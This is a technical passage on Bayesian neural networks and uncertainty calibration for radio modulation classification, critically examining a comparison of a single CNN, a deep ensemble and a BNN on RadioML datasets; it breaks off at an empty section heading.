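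Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units of one network during training and prediction. If the designer fixes the dropout rate, the spread of the predictions need not shrink as the training data grow. Suppose a classifier has a single positive weight, which dropout sets to zero 20% of the time. For a very large input $x$, about 80% of passes give a confidence of almost 100%, and the rest give 50%. The average is about 90%, whether the classifier was trained on a thousand signals or a million.

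The Laplace approximation starts from a network trained in the usual way. It places a normal distribution around the trained weights and sets its width from the curvature of the loss. Where the loss rises steeply, the data constrain the weights tightly and the distribution is narrow. Calculating the curvature for all the weights takes a lot of computation, so engineers often simplify the calculation or apply the method only to the last layer.

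Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of an object sliding over a landscape in which more probable weights lie lower. It repeatedly gives the object a random push, follows its path for a while, and records its position. After enough pushes, the recorded positions are samples from the true posterior. Full-batch HMC uses the whole training set at each step. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), it took several hours on eight graphics processors for networks with only two convolutional layers.

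| Method | What it keeps of the posterior | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Variational inference with independent normals | A mean and a width for each weight | Correlations between weights, and usually other distant solutions |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Variation around one trained network | A width that follows from the data, unless training also sets the dropout rates |
| Laplace approximation | The curvature around one trained network | Skewed shapes and other distant solutions |
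| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | The full shape, if it runs long enough | Regions that a short run has not reached |

Gillis and Trappenberg report that comparisons with HMC have confirmed that the methods that need less computation often differ substantially from it. A test of one approximation is therefore weak evidence about Bayesian averaging itself, and a test of HMC provides little evidence of how dropout will behave.

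### What averaging can and cannot repair

The two-class example has an exact limit. Let the logit be $wx$, and suppose that training at 10 dB has left $w$ with a normal posterior of mean 20 and standard deviation $d$. When $x$ is very large and positive, each sampled rule is almost certain. It chooses +1 if its weight is positive and −1 if its weight is negative. The average is the share of weights above zero:

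$$\text{confidence} \to \Phi(20/d)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The limit is about 84% for $d = 20$ and above 99.99% for $d = 5$. A single rule with $w = 20$ would approach 100%.

The table gives average confidence at three noise levels. The decision is always the sign of $x$, so accuracy is the same for every $d$.

| SNR | Accuracy | Confidence, single rule | Confidence, $d = 5$ | Confidence, $d = 20$ |
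|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 84.0% |
| 0 dB | 84.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 82.9% |
| −10 dB | 62.4% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 83.5% |

With $d = 20$, averaging reduces the overconfidence at −10 dB from 37 percentage points to 21, but it also makes the classifier 16 points underconfident at 10 dB, where its calibration had been nearly perfect. The close match at 0 dB is a coincidence. The wide posterior limits confidence, but confidence still hardly changes down any of the three columns, so the classifier is not responding to the noise.

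Disagreement does not indicate the noise level any better. For $d = 20$, the mutual information is about 0.40 nats at $x = 1$, a typical value of $x$ at 10 dB, and 0.43 nats at $x = 10$, which is extreme even at −10 dB. A threshold on the mutual information could not reliably separate the two conditions.

More clean data removes the ceiling. The standard deviation of a posterior shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples. With a weak prior, the usual large-sample approximation gives $d = 5$ after about 4,000 signals at 10 dB and $d = 1$ after about 100,000. By then the BNN is as overconfident at −10 dB as the single rule. The narrowing is correct for 10 dB, where the right weight is 20, but the right weight at −10 dB is 0.2, and averaging over weights close to 20 cannot reproduce its effect.

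### How far a little Bayes goes

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved a similar limit for real network designs. Hein and colleagues had shown that an ordinary ReLU network approaches 100% confidence as its input grows. The later proof covers ReLU networks with two classes and normally distributed weights. If only the last layer is Bayesian, with final features $h$, mean weights $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the averaged prediction is close to that of a single network with the logit

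$$z = \frac{\mu \cdot h}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8} \, h^{\top} \Sigma h}}$$

As the input grows, so does $h$, and the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate, so the logit levels off. Its limit is at most the length of $\mu$ divided by the product of $\sqrt{\pi/8}$ and the smallest standard deviation of the weights in any direction. For the one-weight example, the formula gives limits of 83% for $d = 20$ and 99.8% for $d = 5$. These are slightly below the exact values because the formula replaces the normal curve with a logistic one. The predicted class does not change, because $z$ has the same sign as the original logit.

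The theorem guarantees a limit below 100%, but the limit may be 99.8%. It depends on the width of the posterior, which the designer can increase by choosing a wider prior. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that a very wide prior also lowers confidence on familiar inputs, the same trade-off as in the table above. They reject the common practice of choosing the width by results on held-out data alone, because those data lie close to the training data. Instead, they chose a width that gave both good predictions on held-out pictures and high entropy on pictures of random noise.

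One test used a network trained to separate two easily confused classes of CIFAR-10 pictures. On noise images with every pixel multiplied by 100, the ordinary network's average confidence was 98.9%. A Laplace approximation on the last layer reduced this to 50.6%, almost the ideal 50%, but it also reduced average confidence on real test pictures from 96.3% to 76.4%.

The theorem doesn't apply to more than two classes, and the results there were less consistent. The next table shows average confidence on noise images that were multiplied by 2,000. The all-layer method simplifies the curvature with Kronecker factors, which break one large matrix into smaller ones.

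| Training data | Classes | Ordinary network | Laplace, last layer | Laplace, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 10 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-10, small pictures | 10 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 61.8% |
| SVHN, house numbers | 10 | 98.7% | 27.5% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-100, small pictures | 100 | 99.5% | 5.9% | 37.1% |

The last-layer method came close to even odds on three of the datasets but failed on MNIST. Kristiadi and colleagues conclude that all their Bayesian methods performed well on such noise, but these results do not support that. They had also used unscaled noise images to set the width of the prior, so the noise was not fully unseen.

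Classifying the CIFAR-10 test set took 1.2 seconds with the ordinary network, 1.7 seconds with the last-layer method and 151 seconds with the all-layer method. The benefit was small on pictures with a normal brightness range. When a network trained on CIFAR-10 was given pictures of house numbers, the last-layer method raised the detection score from 95.8% to 96.4%.

The same researchers lowered the limit itself in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020). Far from the data, the mean of a BNN's logit grows in proportion to the input and its variance grows with the input's square, so the ratio of mean to standard deviation settles at a constant. They add a source of uncertainty whose variance grows with the input's cube. The standard deviation then outgrows the mean, and confidence falls to even odds.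 Engineers can add this term to a trained BNN, and it has almost no effect near the training data.

If the extra variance in the one-weight example with $d = 5$ is $x^3$, the confidence is still above 99.9% at $x = 10$, which is already a rare value at −10 dB, and falls to 58% at $x = 10{,}000$. A guarantee about inputs infinitely far away therefore may not help at the noise levels found in a real receiver. It helps even less if the receiver scales every window to the same power.

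### Weights that the training data leave random

The weight in the one-dimensional example affects the output for every training signal. A large network also has weights, or combinations of weights, that don't affect its output for any training signal, and Izmailov and colleagues found that these can make a faithful BNN fail on noisy signals.

They compared HMC with ordinary training, which looks for the single most probable set of weights. On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, a 20-layer residual network sampled by HMC was over 5 percentage points more accurate than the same network with ordinary training. On the most strongly pixelated pictures, its accuracy was 44%, against 69% for ordinary training. That result came from an earlier HMC study, and the new experiments with smaller networks showed the same pattern:

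- On CIFAR-10, the BNNs had higher accuracy than a deep ensemble on clean pictures. They fell below even a single ordinary network under Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle noise.
- On MNIST with artificial fog or altered brightness, a convolutional BNN with a heavy-tailed prior did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ten networks stayed above 90%.
- When trained on MNIST and tested on photographs of house numbers, convolutional BNNs were almost 20 points less accurate than ordinary networks.

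The BNNs were much more accurate on digits that the researchers had rotated, scaled, sheared or shifted. These comparisons measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether the BNNs' confidence fell when their accuracy did.

The simplest cause is a "dead pixel". The corners of every MNIST picture are black, so a first-layer weight attached to a corner pixel has no effect on the training loss. Its posterior is the same as its prior, so HMC gives it a random value drawn from the prior. If noise lights up the corner, the network multiplies that noise by the random weight and passes the result to the next layer. Ordinary training avoids the problem because weight decay, which corresponds to a prior centred on zero, pulls the unused weight to zero.

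The same applies to any linear combination of inputs that is constant across the training data. If two inputs are always equal, for example, the data determine only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution. Izmailov and colleagues prove this for fully connected layers, and for convolutional layers when the dependence holds within the small patches that the filters cover. To test the explanation, they added noise to MNIST pictures along the 50 directions in which the training pictures varied least. The BNN lost accuracy, while the ordinary network stayed accurate. When they added noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two networks were similarly robust.

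In a linear classifier, random weights of this kind would be useful. Let the logit be $20x + vu$, where the input $u$ was always zero in training and $v$ still has its prior, with mean zero and standard deviation 10. For $x = 0.5$ and $u = 0$, the confidence is 99.995%. If noise makes $u = 1$, the sampled logits have mean 10 and standard deviation 10, and the averaged confidence falls to 84%. The decision stays the same because positive and negative values of $v$ are equally likely. A BNN should become less confident in this way when it receives an unfamiliar input. Ordinary training sets $v$ to zero, so the confidence would stay at 99.995%.

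In a ReLU network, the positive and negative values no longer cancel. A unit that receives only $vu$ never outputs a negative value, so its average output is above zero and grows with the noise. Later layers process this output in the same way as output caused by the signal, so the noise can change the decision as well as the confidence.

Approximations that need less computation often avoid the problem. Ordinary training with weight decay brings the unused weights in each member of a deep ensemble close to zero. Monte Carlo dropout also starts from ordinary training. Variational inference did well in earlier tests too, although its objective alone leaves an unused weight at its prior, a case Izmailov and colleagues analyse separately. So a method can be more robust to noise because it is less faithful to the posterior. But moving unused weights towards zero also removes one source of disagreement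 between the networks when the noise is new.

### Better priors

If the damage comes from the prior, a different prior should reduce it. Izmailov and colleagues propose one for the first layer, called EmpCov, which uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma_x$ of the training inputs:

$$p(w_{\text{first layer}}) = \mathcal{N}(0, \; \alpha \Sigma_x + \epsilon I)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the overall scale, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. The prior is wide where the training inputs vary a lot, but its variance is only $\epsilon$ where they are constant, so the weights there stay near zero even though the data provide no information about them. This prior made BNNs competitive with deep ensembles on many kinds of corruption, and helped particularly with noise. However, the BNN remained less accurate than an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10 pictures with altered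 contrast, and a convolutional network on MNIST improved little until the researchers added a second prior, which limits the sum of the weights in a filter.

EmpCov protects accuracy by making the network ignore directions absent from its training data. In the linear example, it would shrink $v$ and restore confidence to nearly 100%. Ignoring $u$ is right if it contains only noise, but the receiver loses a warning if an unfamiliar $u$ is a sign that conditions have changed.

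Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, instead changes the training by adding a penalty for poor calibration and teaching the BNN to give low confidence on a collection of unfamiliar examples. Since this can harm calibration on familiar inputs, the classifier also abstains where it is likely to be badly calibrated. Huang still calls Bayesian learning a "best-effort method", with reliability that tests may support but the theory does not guarantee.

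Whether noise harms radio BNNs in the same way is an inference, since these experiments all used images. Many receivers take samples faster than the signal changes, so neighbouring samples of a clean signal are nearly equal. Suppose they are exactly equal in training, and the logit is $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. It can also be written as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2)(x_1 + x_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - w_2)(x_1 - x_2)$$

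The second term is always zero in training, so $w_1 - w_2$ stays random. Noise that differs from sample to sample then makes this term nonzero. More generally, training on a clean signal that occupies only part of the frequency band doesn't determine how the network responds to the rest of the band, and white noise fills the whole band.

The effect should be strongest in a BNN trained on noiseless simulations. Training signals at 10 dB contain some noise at every frequency, which somewhat constrains the posterior over those weights. Filtering out the unused frequencies before classification would also reduce the problem. An engineer could test the idea by comparing a BNN's accuracy under noise inside the signal's band with its accuracy under equally strong noise outside it.

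### Cold posteriors

Some BNNs work better when their designers deliberately depart from Bayes' rule. A cold posterior raises the posterior to a power greater than one and rescales it to sum to one:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto p(w \mid D)^{1/T}, \quad T < 1$$

Cooling concentrates probability on the weights that were already most likely. For a normal posterior, it multiplies the standard deviation by $\sqrt{T}$. The improvement is hard to reconcile with the theory, because if the prior and the likelihood were right, the uncooled posterior should give the best predictions on average.

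One explanation for the cold posterior effect is that the likelihood is wrong. *Quantifying uncertainty in deep learning approaches to radio galaxy classification* found the effect in a BNN that sorts images of galaxies made with radio telescopes. Its interpretation is that astronomers had left doubtful galaxies out of the training set, making the labels more certain than the model assumes. Cooling would partly compensate for this mismatch. Adding altered copies of the images to the training set improved the results but did not remove the effect. A radio engineer who discards unclear recordings before training could cause the same mismatch.

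Izmailov and colleagues tested whether cooling also helps with unfamiliar noise, using $T = 0.01$. It improved accuracy under some kinds of noise, reduced it on MNIST digits with altered brightness or added stripes, and brought little overall benefit. The improvements fit their explanation, since cooling makes the random unused weights ten times smaller. But cooling also raises confidence. In the one-weight example, the same temperature reduces $d$ from 20 to 2, and the limit on confidence for extreme inputs rises from 84% to almost exactly 100%.

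### Bayesian models in radio receivers

A receiver that retrains for each block of transmissions has very little training data, though the noise it encounters is mostly like the noise it trained on. Averaging over weights should be most useful when data is this scarce. *Uncertainty-Aware and Reliable Neural MIMO Receivers via Modular Bayesian Deep Learning* (Raviv, Park and colleagues, 2023) studies a receiver with four antennas that separates the symbols of four users. It has three rounds of small networks, and each round passes its probabilities to the next. The receiver learns from a few hundred known symbols, called pilots, at the start of each block.

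Raviv and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout with learned dropout rates and averaged five samples. Averaging only the final output gave more symbol errors than ordinary training. Averaging after every network in the chain gave fewer, and matched the error rate of ordinary training at a signal-to-noise ratio up to 0.2 dB lower for QPSK and up to 1 dB lower for 8PSK. Raviv and colleagues attribute the difference to overconfident early estimates, which the first method passes to later networks uncorrected. The gains appeared at medium to high signal-to-noise ratios, which is plausible because in strong noise most of the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric and a better average over weights cannot remove it.

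Their training was also far from exact Bayesian inference. The loss was the average error per pilot plus the Kullback–Leibler term divided by a constant $\beta$, which Bayes' rule would set to the number of pilots. For 8PSK, $\beta$ was 10,000 but there were only 384 pilots, which is equivalent to counting each pilot about 26 times. Like cooling, this narrows the distribution over the weights.

*A Bayesian Neural Network for Robust Automatic Modulation Classification* (Ben Nasr, Freitas de Araujo-Filho and colleagues, 2025) describes a BNN designed to withstand adversarial attacks, in which an opponent adds a small, calculated disturbance to the signal. Its training penalises the variance of the weights, and its prior has adjustable skew and tails. The BNN resisted three standard attacks better than conventional classifiers when the disturbance was weak compared with the noise. The result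 concerns deliberate attacks, which differ from random noise because they are calculated from the network's own gradients. Penalising variance also makes $d$ smaller, so a network that resists attacks better could still be more overconfident in strong, unseen noise.

*An Uncertainty-Driven Hybrid Deep Learning Approach for Broad-Coverage RF Modulation Recognition* (2026) uses Monte Carlo dropout to decide how much computation to use on each signal. A fast convolutional network first classifies the signal in about 0.14 milliseconds. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the signal goes to a second, recurrent network. The scheme depends on uncertainty being high when the first network is wrong, including in strong noise.

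Bayesian neural networks do not always become less certain as noise grows. *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Deep Learning-Based Automatic Modulation Classification* uses one as a baseline, of the kind Luu, Park and Hong proposed for modulation classification in 2024. On signals the network classified correctly, its predictions varied more at −10 dB than at 0 or 8 dB. But on signals it got wrong, its predictions mostly showed almost no spread, even at −10 dB.

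## What did a direct comparison on noisy radio signals find?

*An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Deep Learning-Based Automatic Modulation Classification*, a 2025 study by Huian Yang and Rajeev Sahay, compared one convolutional neural network (CNN), an ensemble of 15 CNNs and a Bayesian neural network (BNN) on the same radio signals. The BNN's predictions showed almost no spread on wrong answers. Yang and Sahay concluded that the ensemble represents uncertainty best and that the BNN is overconfident even when it is wrong. The results reasonably support the conclusion about the ensemble at noise levels covered in training. The conclusion about the BNN rests on the width of an interval, which can be narrow for reasons other than overconfidence.

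### The signals

Yang and Sahay used two public datasets. O'Shea and West (2016) simulated the signals in the first, RadioML 2016.10a, and describe their method in *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio*. Its eight digital modulations carry the works of Shakespeare, scrambled so that all symbols are equally common, and its three analogue ones carry a podcast. The simulation shifts each signal's frequency and timing and adds fading and Gaussian noise. O'Shea and West then scaled every example to the same energy, so stronger noise doesn't make the network's inputs larger.

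The podcast has silent stretches, which give a classifier little information. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Deep Meets Classical* that even at 18 dB their classifiers confused two of the analogue modulations, because the two are hard to tell apart when the sound is faint. A calibrated classifier should therefore be unsure about some signals in this dataset that have very little noise.

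The second dataset, RadioML 2018.01a, uses signals introduced in *Over the Air Deep Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (O'Shea, Roy and Clancy, 2017). Its 24 modulations include several that are hard to tell apart, such as quadrature amplitude modulation (QAM) with 64, 128 and 256 points. The signal-to-noise ratios that Yang and Sahay give don't match those of the datasets, which are listed in *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026).

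| | RadioML 2016.10a | RadioML 2018.01a |
|---|---|---|
| Modulations | 11 | 24 |
| Samples per signal | 128 | 1,024 |
| Number of signals | 220,000 | More than 2.5 million |
| SNR range of the dataset | −20 to 18 dB | −20 to 30 dB |
| SNR range given by Yang and Sahay | −10 to 20 dB | −20 to 18 dB |

The range they give for the second dataset is actually that of the first, so this may be a writing error. They report interval widths at −10, 0 and 8 dB, which are within every version of the ranges.

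A more important discrepancy is that Yang and Sahay describe the second dataset as recorded over the air, but its signals at −10 dB are almost certainly simulated. They suggest that the dataset's complex real-world signals explain why the BNN's accuracy fell there. O'Shea and colleagues did send signals between two radios in a laboratory, but all 1.44 million of those recordings were at about 10 dB. DeepSig, which distributes the datasets, describes the public version as a mixture of simulated and recorded signals, though its file name resembles the label of one of the simulated sets.

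The larger number of similar classes could explain the BNN's lower accuracy. In simulations with only Gaussian noise, O'Shea and colleagues' network made most of its errors between closely related modulations, and the researchers expected any method to struggle with these when the recording is short. Accuracy can also be lower on recorded signals than on simulated ones. One of their networks scored 94% on simulated signals and 87% on recorded ones, although the two radios were right next to each other.

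The same signal-to-noise ratio in decibels may not mean the same amount of noise in both datasets. O'Shea and colleagues give the ratio per transmitted symbol instead of per sample. If a receiver takes eight samples of each symbol, the ratio per sample is 9 dB lower.

### One network, fifteen networks and a BNN

Each CNN has four convolutional layers with 256, 128, 64 and 64 filters, followed by a layer of 128 units and a softmax output. Dropout switches off 20% of the units in each convolutional layer during training. Yang and Sahay trained 15 copies from different random starts, each for 100 passes through the training data, and averaged the copies' softmax probabilities.

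The three models were trained on 80% of the signals at each signal-to-noise ratio and tested on the other 20%. The training data therefore included every noise level in the test, even −10 dB, so the experiment doesn't show how the models behave at a noise level missing from training.

The single CNN may have been easy to beat. Its listed layers include no pooling to shorten the signal between convolutions, so unless the convolutions skip samples, the layer of 128 units alone has more than eight million weights for a signal of 1,024 samples. O'Shea and colleagues' residual network had 236,344 weights in total. Larger networks tended to be more overconfident in the 2017 experiments by Guo and colleagues, although later work found no general trend. A smaller CNN, or one with its temperature adjusted after training, might have given better probabilities.

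Yang and Sahay describe the BNN in much less detail. They cite an earlier modulation classifier by Luu, Park and Hong, but don't give the BNN's layers, its prior, the method used to approximate the posterior or the number of samples averaged for each prediction, or explain how they tuned it. Their results therefore apply to one BNN whose design readers can't reconstruct, rather than to Bayesian networks in general.

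*Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for radio galaxy classification* (2024) found that some Bayesian neural networks beat an ensemble and others did not, depending on the approximation used. It measured how far predictive entropy departed from the actual error rate, so lower scores are better. The score was 12.8 for variational inference, 14.8 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 24.4 for an ensemble of ten networks and 25.8 for Monte Carlo dropout. The comparison wasn't entirely even, because it used the middle 64% of the predictions for the Bayesian methods and all ten predictions for the ensemble. The galaxy images also differ greatly from modulated radio signals.

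Yang and Sahay also say that their ensemble needs less computation than a BNN, but they report no timings. A BNN that averages 15 samples needs 15 passes through a network, the same number as an ensemble of 15 networks. If each weight has a normal distribution, the BNN stores two numbers per weight, while the ensemble stores 15.

### Accuracy and probability scores

The ensemble had the highest overall accuracy on both datasets, and the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) and Brier score at every signal-to-noise ratio. The BNN's accuracy dropped sharply on the dataset with 24 modulations. Yang and Sahay plot these results as curves but don't list the values.

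The ensemble seems to have been only slightly more accurate than the single CNN, since Yang and Sahay describe the two as similar on ordinary signals when they introduce a later test. Small gaps at a single noise level could also be due to chance. A fifth of the 2016 dataset is 2,200 signals per noise level, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about one percentage point. Yang and Sahay describe only one ensemble for each dataset, so it is unclear how much the curves would change if they trained another.

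A better NLL and Brier score than a single CNN's are close to guaranteed. Averaging never gives a worse Brier score than the members have on average, and the same is true of the NLL. If member $m$ of an ensemble of $M$ gives the true class a probability of $p_m$, then

$$-\ln \left( \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m \right) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \left( -\ln p_m \right)$$

For example, if two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the true class, their NLLs are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. The averaged prediction of 0.5 has an NLL of 0.69. An ensemble's NLL can therefore never be worse than the average of its members' NLLs, and a single CNN of the same design is much like one of those members. The only informative results are the size of the improvement and whether a method that needs less computation could match it.

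The comparison with the BNN is more informative, because no such rule applies. It shows that this ensemble gave better probabilities than this BNN on seen noise. But the NLL and Brier score combine accuracy with calibration, so the BNN could have scored worse because it recognised fewer signals, because its confidence was wrong, or both.

At very low signal-to-noise ratios, we can separate these explanations by comparing each model with one that ignores the signal and gives every class the same probability. Below about −10 dB, all the methods that Yin and colleagues tested on the 2016 dataset were close to guessing. A model that ignores the signal has an NLL of $\ln 11 = 2.40$ with 11 modulations and $\ln 24 = 3.18$ with 24. Its Brier score, which Yang and Sahay don't divide by the number of classes, is 0.91 or 0.96. If a model has a higher NLL than this, its low accuracy can't explain the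 result, so it must be giving too much probability to wrong classes.

### What the width of an interval measures

Yang and Sahay's main measure of uncertainty is a confidence interval around the average probability $\bar p$ of a class:

$$\bar p \pm z \sqrt{\frac{S^2}{B}}$$

Here $S^2$ is the variance of the networks' predictions, $B$ is the number of networks or samples, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. A single CNN gives only one prediction, and its interval is assigned a width of zero.

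On the dataset with 24 modulations, they compared the widths for right and wrong answers:

| Answers | SNR | Ensemble | BNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | −10 dB | Wide | Some narrow, some moderate |
| Right | 0 and 8 dB | Narrower, but still wider than the BNN's | Mostly narrow |
| Wrong | −10 dB | Wide | Mostly near zero |
| Wrong | 0 and 8 dB | Still wide on average | Still narrow |

They interpret a wide interval on a wrong answer as appropriate caution and a narrow one as misplaced confidence. But the formula gives the standard error of an average, which indicates how precisely the average of $B$ predictions estimates the average of infinitely many. Adding predictions narrows the interval even if the networks disagree as much as before.

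Suppose the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.4, roughly what results when half the networks give BPSK a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The 95% interval is 0.40 wide with the ensemble's 15 predictions, but would be 0.16 wide with 100 and 0.05 with 1,000. If the BNN used 100 samples, the ensemble's intervals would be 2.6 times as wide as the BNN's for the same amount of disagreement. Yang and Sahay don't state the number of samples, so readers can't work out from the interval widths how much the two models differ in disagreement. Comparing the standard deviations, or drawing 15 samples from the BNN, would remove this problem.

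An interval's width also depends on the probability. When a class has a probability of $p$, a small change in its logit changes the probability by about $p(1-p)$ times as much. The same spread in the logits therefore produces a wider interval near 0.5 than near 0 or 1. The next table shows the approximate widths when the logits have a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Average probability of the chosen class | Width, 15 predictions | Width, 100 predictions |
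|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 0.90 | 0.046 | 0.018 |
| 0.50 | 0.127 | 0.049 |
| 0.10 | 0.046 | 0.018 |
| 0.05 | 0.024 | 0.009 |

An interval of 0.046 could surround a confidence of 90% or 10%. When there are 24 possible modulations and the noise is very strong, the highest probability may be little more than 5%, so the intervals will be narrow even if the networks disagree about the logits.

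This could explain the BNN's results at −10 dB. The signals it classified correctly were probably a little clearer than the rest, with confidence closer to 50%, where intervals are wider. The signals it got wrong may have had low probabilities for every class, which would give them intervals close to zero. The BNN's samples would then consistently show that the class is unclear, which is a reasonable result for a signal that noise has made unrecognisable.

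The share of confident answers is consistent with this explanation. Yang and Sahay counted how often each model gave its chosen class a probability above 80%, and the BNN did so least often. They therefore call the BNN underconfident, although they had earlier called it overconfident because its intervals were narrow. A model whose samples agree on spread-out probabilities would have both narrow intervals and few confident answers. Having few confident answers also limits how many confident mistakes it could make.

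The BNN's higher NLL is evidence against the idea that it simply returned nearly equal probabilities in strong noise. If it did, its NLL there should be close to the value for guessing and hardly different from the ensemble's. A clear gap at −20 dB would suggest that some of its wrong answers were confident. The average confidence of the BNN's wrong answers at each noise level would show whether they were, but Yang and Sahay don't report it.

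Interval width was a poor indicator of errors for this BNN at −10 dB. A supervisor that withheld the answers with the widest intervals would have withheld many right answers and let through most of the wrong ones. Confidence or predictive entropy might still have worked because, unlike width, they distinguish a probability of 10% from one of 90%.

The ensemble's wide intervals are also questionable. Well-trained networks should nearly agree at a noise level included in their training data, so if Yang and Sahay's networks disagreed strongly at −10 dB, they may have overfitted the training signals in different ways. Their disagreement could still be a useful warning. But if better training made the networks agree, the intervals would shrink, and the improved ensemble would look more overconfident by Yang and Sahay's standard.

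### Coverage and confident answers

Coverage normally means the share of inputs whose prediction set contains the true class. When noise makes signals harder to classify, their prediction sets can include more classes to keep coverage at, say, 90%. Zhang and colleagues use this meaning of coverage for their modulation classifier. One version of their method is designed to produce the smallest sets, while two others are designed for equal coverage at every signal-to-noise ratio.

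Yang and Sahay use "coverage" differently. They count a signal as covered if the interval for its true class contains 1. A stricter version also requires the interval for every other class to contain 0. The ensemble had a higher "coverage proportion" than the BNN in both versions. They give the single CNN a score of zero because it has no interval.

An ensemble can score worse on this measure when its networks agree. If all 15 networks give the true class a probability of 0.99, the 95% interval has no width, so it doesn't contain 1 and the signal doesn't count as covered. If 14 networks instead give the true class 0.999 and one gives it 0.5, the average falls to 0.97, but the disagreement widens the interval until its upper end is 1.03, and the signal counts as covered.

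The measure also becomes harder to satisfy as the number of predictions grows. Probabilities between 0 and 1 have a limited variance for any given average, and from this limit it follows that the interval can contain 1 only if

$$\bar p \;\ge\; \frac{B - 1}{B - 1 + z^2}$$

For a 95% interval to cover a signal, the average probability of the true class must be at least 0.78 with 15 predictions, 0.96 with 100 and 0.996 with 1,000. The model therefore classified every covered signal correctly and with high confidence, so the coverage proportion can't exceed the accuracy. The BNN had lower accuracy and fewer confident answers, and it may also have used more samples. We would expect a lower score from these facts alone, so the score adds little evidence about the quality of the BNN's uncertainty estimates.

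The share of answers above 80% confidence has a different limitation, because a large share is a fault only if too many of those answers are wrong. The single CNN had the largest share and the BNN the smallest, and Yang and Sahay conclude that the ensemble strikes a balance between overconfidence and underconfidence. But if a CNN gives 700 of 1,000 answers with more than 80% confidence and 665 of them are right, their accuracy is 95%, so they are not overconfident on the whole. An ensemble with 600 such answers would be less confident, but not necessarily better calibrated.

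The right share of confident answers also changes with the noise. At −20 dB, where every answer is close to a guess, it should be almost zero, and the model with the fewest confident answers is probably the best of the three. At 18 dB it should be high, except for signals that remain ambiguous, such as the silent stretches of the podcast. An ensemble will usually give fewer confident answers than a single CNN, because averaging the members' predictions can't produce a confidence above the members' average, so ranking between the other two models doesn't show that the ensemble is calibrated.

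Yang and Sahay don't report the expected calibration error (ECE) or any score for how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones. They also don't test the CNN after temperature scaling, so it is hard to tell how much of the ensemble's benefit requires training 15 networks. In Rahaman and Thiery's image experiment, temperature scaling reduced a single network's ECE more than averaging did, although averaging gave a better NLL.

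### Deliberate perturbations

Yang and Sahay also tested the models on adversarial signals. They calculated how each value in a signal should change to increase a network's error, then moved every value by the same small amount in that direction. When the power of this disturbance was 5 dB above that of the noise, or about three times as large, the ensemble kept more of its accuracy than the CNN. It also withstood stronger disturbances, at 10 dB, better than the BNN. Yang and Sahay regard this as evidence of better uncertainty estimates, but they measured only accuracy, not whether the ensemble became less certain about the altered signals. Their formula also uses the gradient of one network, so the disturbance may have worked less well against the other 14. An earlier paper by Sahay and colleagues, *A deep ensemble based wireless receiver architecture*, found that attacks designed for one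 type of network did not transfer directly to others.

### Later evidence

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the comparison, but other studies support parts of it. *Ensemble of Convolution Neural Networks for Improving Automatic Modulation Classification Performance* (Le, Doan and Hoang, 2022), which came out before Yang and Sahay's paper, combined CNNs of different designs to recognise 26 modulations. The best combination was right on about 52% of signals at −20 dB, compared with 49% for the best single network. The study didn't measure uncertainty. Its accuracy is far above what others obtain at −20 dB on RadioML, which may be partly because its signals were eight times as long as those in the 2016 dataset. This gap is another reason not to compare results from different datasets by decibels alone.

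Yin and colleagues did the closest check on the single CNN by measuring calibration on the 2016 dataset. They trained a CNN with about 198,000 weights on signals from all 20 noise levels. They also trained a classifier made of many small decision trees on statistics calculated from each signal. The table gives the average ECE over five training runs.

| Classifier | All noise levels | 0 dB and below | 6 dB and above |
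|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 1.6% | 6.6% | 7.3% |
| CNN, temperature 1.06 | 1.5% | 5.6% | 7.8% |
| Decision trees | 1.2% | 5.9% | 7.6% |
| Decision trees, temperature 0.95 | 1.3% | 6.7% | 7.2% |

Over the whole dataset, the CNN was almost calibrated before any correction, so a single CNN isn't necessarily badly overconfident on these signals. Yang and Sahay's CNN may not have been as well calibrated, since Yin and colleagues used a smaller network, trained it for at most 12 passes and ended training early if it stopped improving.

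Before any correction, the ECE within each noise range is roughly four to six times the ECE over the whole dataset. This is because errors in opposite directions cancel in the overall figure, as Yin and colleagues note. A temperature of 1.06 lowered the CNN's confidence, which improved its calibration at 0 dB and below but worsened it at 6 dB and above. A temperature of 0.95 raised the decision trees' confidence and had the reverse effect on their calibration. Both classifiers therefore seem to be overconfident in strong noise and underconfident in weak noise.

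A classifier that only partly recognises the noise level would behave this way. It would treat noisy signals as somewhat cleaner than they are and clean signals as noisier, so its confidence would stay too close to the average for the whole dataset. If Yang and Sahay's CNN had the same pattern, averaging 15 copies would improve calibration at low signal-to-noise ratios by reducing confidence, but could harm it at high ones, where the CNN's many confident answers might have been justified.

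### A fairer comparison

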